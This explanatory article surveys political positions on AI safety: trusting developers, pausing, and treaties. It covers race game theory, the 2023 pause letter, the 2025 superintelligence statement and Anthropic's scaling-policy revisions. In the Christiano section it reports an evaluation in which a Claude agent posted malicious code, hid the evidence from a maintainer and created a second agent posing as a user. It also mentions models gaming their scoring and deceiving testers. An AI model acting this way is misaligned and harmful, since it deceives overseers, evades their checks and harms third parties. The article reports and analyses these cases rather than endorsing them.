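# Political Positions on AI Safety: Trusting Developers, Slowing Down and International Agreement

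## The three strategies and what divides their supporters

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Most of the political argument about it concerns the few frontier AI companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The most serious worry is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. If people built such a system and could not control it, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

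People who share this worry disagree about what to do. By late 2026, responses included a plan by AI companies to slow down together, an accord at the White House and several bills in Congress. Most proposals draw on three strategies.

One strategy is to rely on the developers. Companies test their own models, decide which are too dangerous to release, and pay for research on alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. When companies both write and enforce the safety rules, this is called self-regulation. One argument for leaving developers free to move ahead is that alignment researchers need the newest models, both to study and to use as research assistants. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument and then criticises it.

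Another strategy is to slow down or stop. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capability without halting it. Both give alignment researchers and lawmakers more time. A stop is unilateral if a company or country halts whether or not its rivals do. The usual objection to a unilateral stop is that the rivals will carry on.

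Another strategy is a binding agreement between states. Governments would accept common limits and check that the others were keeping them (verification). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a collective decision not to build the most advanced AI, but also milder rules that would require safety testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities without capping capability.

The three strategies address different questions, so one person can support all of them. Relying on developers concerns who does the safety work, slowing down concerns speed, and a treaty is a way of holding everyone to what they have agreed. Someone can want a treaty, expect it to take ten years, and accept company safeguards until then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on all three strategies in the pacing plan of September 2026. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plan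 as a combination of outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among democracies and an approach to China.

### Why developers race

In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post, a philosophy teacher reports that students who understand the argument that AI is dangerous often ask first why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, rivals will. This pressure on each developer to go faster because its rivals might is called race dynamics.

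The table illustrates this logic with two companies, A and B, that each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers represent how good the outcome is for each company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because A would still do better by racing even if it were certain that B would slow.

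If winning the race may itself end in disaster, the lone racer's payoff might fall from 4 to 2. When B slows, A then gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so mutual slowing is now stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because a company that slows while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1. Each company's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, so A should slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow. This is why supporters of a treaty care so much about verification.

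The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument. The starting values match those in a table by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who focus mainly on states and make restraint stable in a different way. First they cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, arguing that a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the data centre. Then they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect what cooperation could add. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also treats a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma" with two stable outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

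How bad would disaster have to be before restraint made sense? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model of two states that lets one work this out. A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a rate they draw from surveys of AI researchers, and the catastrophe strikes both sides. They measure its cost against the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

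- If losing control costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the altered table.
- Above that, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

If the loser of the race still keeps 30% of the prize, the threshold for a stable mutual pause falls to about 0.8.

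In the same model, an uneven race is harder to slow because the leader may choose to pause while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices in a two-player game. Unsafe development earned more points than safe development in every round. Over the whole race, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Safety is therefore the better joint policy once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%, although the incentive to choose unsafe development in each round doesn't change.

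These models show that racing need not be the rational choice. Which table describes the real contest depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, and the models can't settle that, though it is much of what people are arguing about. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more than two competitors would leave less room for a pause. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

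### The questions on which people divide

Supporters of the three strategies disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, how soon dangerous AI may come, whether rivals would stop, whether companies can be trusted, and what would be lost by delaying.

The question of alignment is the hardest to settle with evidence. Optimists expect today's techniques, with improvements, to keep working as models become more capable. Pessimists expect them to fail when failure would do the most harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no decisive test is possible until sufficiently capable systems exist, and that testing one may itself cause an accident. Timing matters because states need years to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections. A person who expects dangerous AI within two years will therefore look first at what companies and governments can do with the powers they already have.

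The argument about rivals is mainly about China. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported that President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. China called the American companies' proposal to slow down a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

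Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, argued in 2025 that no true race was yet under way. They cited the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supported the idea that it was racing to build human-level AI. They feared that an American sprint would provoke the race it was meant to win. Sceptics of a halt can point to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's spending is weak evidence of a state's intentions, but a treaty would have to bind Alibaba as well as the Chinese government.

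The industry itself is divided over whether to trust companies with safety. Huamani reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Doubters can point to OpenAI, which promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. Someone who distrusts companies does not necessarily trust governments, and may fear a single state-run AI project even more than several competing private ones.

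Delay also has drawbacks. If aligned AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, every year of waiting leaves people without those benefits, as opponents of racing also grant. SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) warn in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* that if a halt stops AI research while computer chips keep improving, developers could make a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capability when the halt ends.

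### How difficulty and timing favour different strategies

The same analysis considers the questions about alignment and timing together. Its three strategies do not exactly match those above. *Cooperative Development* leaves the work to several developers under national and international rules, and aims to deploy defensive technology before dangerous AI spreads. *Global Moratorium* uses an international agreement to halt or sharply slow development above a certain capability level. *Strategic Advantage* is a deliberate race to win, in which the United States or an alliance takes over the leading projects, in law or in effect.

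SammyDMartin and colleagues then ask which strategy looks best for a given difficulty of alignment and a given wait until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. In outline, their answers are these:

| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment easy** | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
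| **Alignment moderately hard** | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Stricter Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| **Alignment very hard** | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, at least under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is very hard and time is short, it makes no difference who builds the technology first, because nobody can control it. If alignment is easy and time is short, the danger lies in who gets the technology and what they do with it, so a lead is worth having. On extremely short timelines, however, the case for a moratorium is stronger even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. If the technology is decades away, regulators and researchers have time to catch up in the ordinary way.

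The map assumes that a person starts with no preference among the strategies and that all of them are feasible. But the analysis ranks a moratorium as the least likely to happen, and warns that a botched one, which slowed only the most careful developers, could be worse than none. It also finds that some choices are easier to reverse than others. Governments could gradually tighten Cooperative Development into a moratorium, whereas a country that has begun to race will struggle to regain its rivals' trust, which is a reason to try the cooperative options early. The analysis dates from December 2024 and gives 2027 as its example of an "extremely short" timeline.

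### How far apart the experts are

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, shows how far opinion can move. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. SammyDMartin and colleagues listed him in 2024 among the supporters of Cooperative Development, and he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

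He gave a stronger warning in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke beside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and saw meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their reasons: training rewards a model for a high score, which is not the same as making it want to help, and models are learning to game the scoring. Hinton added that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

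Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request. The episode is good evidence that a current model will deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence for a date, and the phrase "high risk" gives no numerical estimate.

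*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a very different picture. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To meet the institute's demanding definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

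The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. People with that outlook have more reason to consider the benefits that a delay would postpone.

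Part of the gap arises because the panel and Christiano were answering different questions. An AI system could do catastrophic damage long before it outperformed the best professionals in every office job, so a person could accept both the panel's date and Christiano's warning. The panel's near-term forecasts also soon looked too low. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to be less confident in the panel's later dates, though it does not refute the median of 2050. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for short timelines, moved their dates later during 2025 and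 earlier again in 2026.

Even a firm date for advanced AI would not determine which strategy a person supports. Christiano, whose forecast is among the most pessimistic, announced in September that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

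## Public calls to stop: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, began the best-known public campaign to halt AI development. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its open letter, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement that went further, calling for an indefinite ban on developing superintelligence.

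### The six-month pause

The 2023 pause letter said AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could reliably control. It warned of machine-made propaganda, lost jobs and eventually a loss of control over civilisation, and said decisions about these risks should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It also cited OpenAI's suggestion that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and replied, "That point is now."

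The 2023 letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer. If the companies did not arrange one quickly, governments should impose it. People could keep using existing models, and most AI research could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed measuring a system's power by compute, so that a pause could apply to every training run above a threshold.

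Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text. Three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories included no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The institute believed the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on.

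No major company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have made little difference to it. The letter had more effect on public debate. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI.

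### What the extra time was for

The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols. Meanwhile, policymakers would work on new regulators, liability rules and public funding for safety research. The institute admitted that this would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will.

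Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the problem. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In September 2026 he proposed pacing development rather than pausing it.

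This reasonably explains why time is worth more now, but it probably understates what researchers could have done in 2023. OpenAI had already reported a test in which GPT-4, with prompting, tricked a human worker into solving a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The blogger Scott Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers that year, and they told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Amodei had also opposed a pause in an earlier interview, calling it impossible because of two obstacles that remain today: geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and trillions of dollars of capital stood against even a modest slowdown.

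### Pausing later, on a condition

In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander describes an online debate that the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023 for people who already believed AI was dangerous. He reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but Alexander thought they had done so to show support for one or another stronger position. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

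Some participants preferred to wait for what Alexander called a "surgical pause", in which the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to work with. The pause lasts slightly less than the developers' lead over less careful rivals. With a lead of two years, they could spend almost two years on safety and still finish first. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how long the lead is.

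An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab suggested tying the pause to tests of what a model can do. Developers might have to stop, for example, once a model could carry out 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. They could resume only after showing that they had dealt with the risk. The researcher expected such a rule to attract wide support because nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. But the rule would work only if the tests detected the danger in time, and a model that could deceive its testers might pass them.

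David Manheim, another participant, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate advanced models. Alexander described a version in which development would pause only until the regulator was ready. Because treaties take years, supporters of an early pause also feared that governments would start too late if they waited for clear evidence of danger. Companies soon wrote conditions like those the anonymous researcher favoured into their own safety policies.

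### Faster chips and careless rivals

Another objection to any pause is that AI capability could jump suddenly when it ends. As chips improve during a pause, unused computing power builds up, which people in the field call a compute or hardware overhang. If companies use it all at once, they lose the chance to find and fix faults in a series of slightly better models.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. If the compute a fixed budget can buy doubles every two years, a company could train with about 19% more compute for the same money after a six-month pause, and with eight times as much after six years. The jump would be larger if companies also stockpiled chips. The objection is therefore fairly weak against the 2023 letter and much stronger against a long ban. Supporters of a long ban can reply that the jump would take developers roughly to where they would have been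 anyway, only later, and that governments could restrict chips as well as training. Those restrictions would get harder to maintain over decades. Alexander expected that better chips and training methods would eventually let people build advanced AI on ordinary laptops, and then a government would have to restrict all computing or give up.

The other common objection is that only careful developers would stop. Nora Belrose, who argued in the debate that a pause would backfire, expected illegal labs to rent hardware abroad and the least cautious researchers to take jobs in countries that had not paused. She expected governments outside the agreement to invest more in the hope of taking the lead. She also feared war, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had written that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

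The Future of Life Institute had replied to a milder form of this objection in 2023 by arguing that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Manheim defended treaties in general, noting that countries have kept to bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and that arms treaties have limited the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Alexander added that a government could begin negotiations without risk and sign only if enough other countries did. That answers people who say China will never agree, but it doesn't help a company considering stopping alone.

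By the end, Manheim came to think most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

### From a pause to a prohibition

From the start, some campaigners had wanted a pause longer than six months. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members want a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. They also want an international agency to oversee the technology. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests in San Francisco, told Alexander that people like her mostly wanted a pause long enough for alignment research to succeed, or to keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible.

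Yudkowsky thought the 2023 letter asked for too little and did not sign it. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did sign. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt. They argue that developers make a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, without writing its goals directly or being able to determine them by inspecting the numbers. Those goals may differ from the intended ones, much as humans invented contraception even though evolution selected them for having descendants. They argue that a superintelligence with goals of its own would take resources that people need to live, and that people could neither stop it nor learn from the mistake and try again.

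If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a lead over careless rivals is worth nothing, so they want everyone to stop, and MIRI has drafted a treaty to that end. The weak point is their near-certainty that anything like current methods would fail. Many researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI nearer 10%. That may well justify a ban, but at that level it still matters a great deal who builds the technology and how carefully.

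The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared the following month. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| **What would stop** | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
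| **For how long** | At least six months | No fixed period |
| **Condition for restarting** | None | Scientific consensus and public support |
| **Who would act** | AI labs, or governments if the labs did not | Not specified |

Criticisms of the letter help explain the change. A six-month pause ends on schedule even if AI is no safer, whereas a conditional ban lasts until its conditions are met. Several leading companies were also now saying openly that they meant to build superintelligence, which made it a more visible target. Banning only superintelligence leaves other AI untouched, which made the statement easier to sign. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted developers to move fast on tools that help cure diseases, but not on "autonomous smarter-than-human machines".

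Russell, who signed both texts, said that the statement was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The word "prohibition" suggests more than that. The practical difference depends on how hard the conditions would be to meet, but the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support would be enough. Matthew Barnett had warned in the 2023 debate that a temporary pause could become permanent, as the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests did. Alexander thought that never building advanced AI would also be dangerous. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought it more likely than not that a world without AI would face catastrophe or steep decline within a century.

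The narrower target is also harder to enforce, because no one can tell before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence, whereas a regulator can estimate the run's compute in advance.

### Who signed, and what the public thought

The 2025 statement drew the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates. Hinton signed the 2025 statement but had not signed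 the 2023 letter, which came out while he still worked for Google. The statement later passed 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The institute released a poll at the same time. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. On AI development more generally, 73% supported a slow, heavily regulated approach. Only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

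Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% of adults wanted superhuman AI never to exist. That leaves about 34% who would accept it once it was safe. Both groups oppose building it now, but those who said "never" do not share the statement's view of when a ban could end. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone outside the 5%, even people with no clear view and the roughly 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes.

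The survey's wording may have encouraged caution. Respondents first read that supporters of superhuman AI promised "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks. However, the respondents who knew most about current AI were the most cautious. Of those who scored high on questions about it, 72% wanted either proof of safety first or no superhuman AI at all, compared with 49% of those who scored low.

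Respondents also rated each policy separately, so they could support both a pause and regulation. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely US voters that set the options against each other, found that a majority favoured measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or no regulation. The two polls are compatible. Many Americans would probably accept a ban on superintelligence, but it is not clear that they would choose one over strict safety rules.

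### The campaign in 2026

Congress had passed no such ban by early December 2026, but the campaign had grown a great deal. In March, trade union bodies and Christian groups joined PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). PauseAI's first British protest, in London in 2023, drew two people. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands had signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade.

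The newer campaigns differ in what they ask for. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by online video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, held across the United States on 20 October, wanted an immediate freeze on development. Their partners included a nurses' union and several environmental groups. Protesters at OpenAI's headquarters that day also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

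The Future of Life Institute has also called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better models, which then build better ones still. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), made this demand in September in *We must pressure AI companies*. Companies already do some of this work, whereas a ban on superintelligence concerns a system that does not yet exist, so a regulator could start by asking companies what they are doing.

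## Anthropic's safety policy as a test of company promises

In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It was the first AI company to state in writing which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards, and it promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The policy is the best case for relying on developers, because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it wrote, and the promise requires little of the company until a dangerous model appears. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times and dropped the promise to pause, so its record is also evidence of how well such promises last under competition.

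### How a responsible scaling policy works

When it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original as a set of "if-then" commitments. They work in four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. Staff regularly test the models for signs that they are near the threshold. They have to bring out a model's best performance, because a determined user would.
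3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put a stricter set of safeguards in place.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training or holds back the release until they are.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

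Under ASL-3, Anthropic tries to prevent misuse by running classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. It also restricts access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to prevent theft. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. It credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, which is what a company rule ought to do, though only Anthropic can know what it would have built without the policy. That same month, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the change narrowed the standard just as the company had to start meeting it.

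Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold proved harder than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are already available.

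Anthropic's (2026) change log for the policy also lists small lapses from the policy's first year. Staff finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the time between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't need any outsider's agreement to make the change.

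### What became of the promise to pause

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Created the safety levels and an implied duty to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause and added public risk reports |
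| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let a trust that helps govern Anthropic ask for outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy has no such commitment. According to Firstpost,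 the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

The promise had always included an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From the second version of the policy on, it was enough that another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

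Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation. The commenter had read the policy as unconditional and called making it conditional a "massive" change.

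The texts support the commenter's view of the first year, since a rival with poor safeguards is hardly an extreme emergency. Karnofsky's description is accurate from October 2024 onward. But Anthropic put the promise at the front and the exception in a footnote, so people unsurprisingly remembered the promise.

### The company's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that it could not keep the promise alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act together, but the test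 results were too ambiguous, and the federal government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, while its models were close to the threshold, Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0 of the policy with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into a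 single year. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did some of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

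Williams and Freund were milder. They feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that companies which had copied its policy would now copy the retreat. They also argued that a real pause would have been a convincing warning to governments because the company would have given up so much. If a company reports that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway, governments won't react the same way. They added that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

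Even so, they preferred the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already thought the company was unlikely ever to pause. That is a fair defence of the 2026 decision, but it weakens the case for self-regulation because it implies that the original promise was never likely to hold when it mattered.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Critics who had expected Anthropic to give in to commercial pressure every time were wrong in this case. But the old promise had covered training as well as release, and the company had told outsiders in advance what would trigger a pause.

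### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Protection against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead.

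The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, replaces some of the old requirements. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. To check, it compared the system with bounties it ran between April and September.

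Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that the public cannot use, whereas safety documents usually cover a single model. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

### The race to the top

In its case for dropping the pause, Anthropic assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Amodei (2026) defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". In his view, powerful AI will have many developers, so the danger depends heavily on how carefully they build it. A company that builds carefully and still succeeds can reduce the risk from everyone's models, because competitors will adopt its methods.

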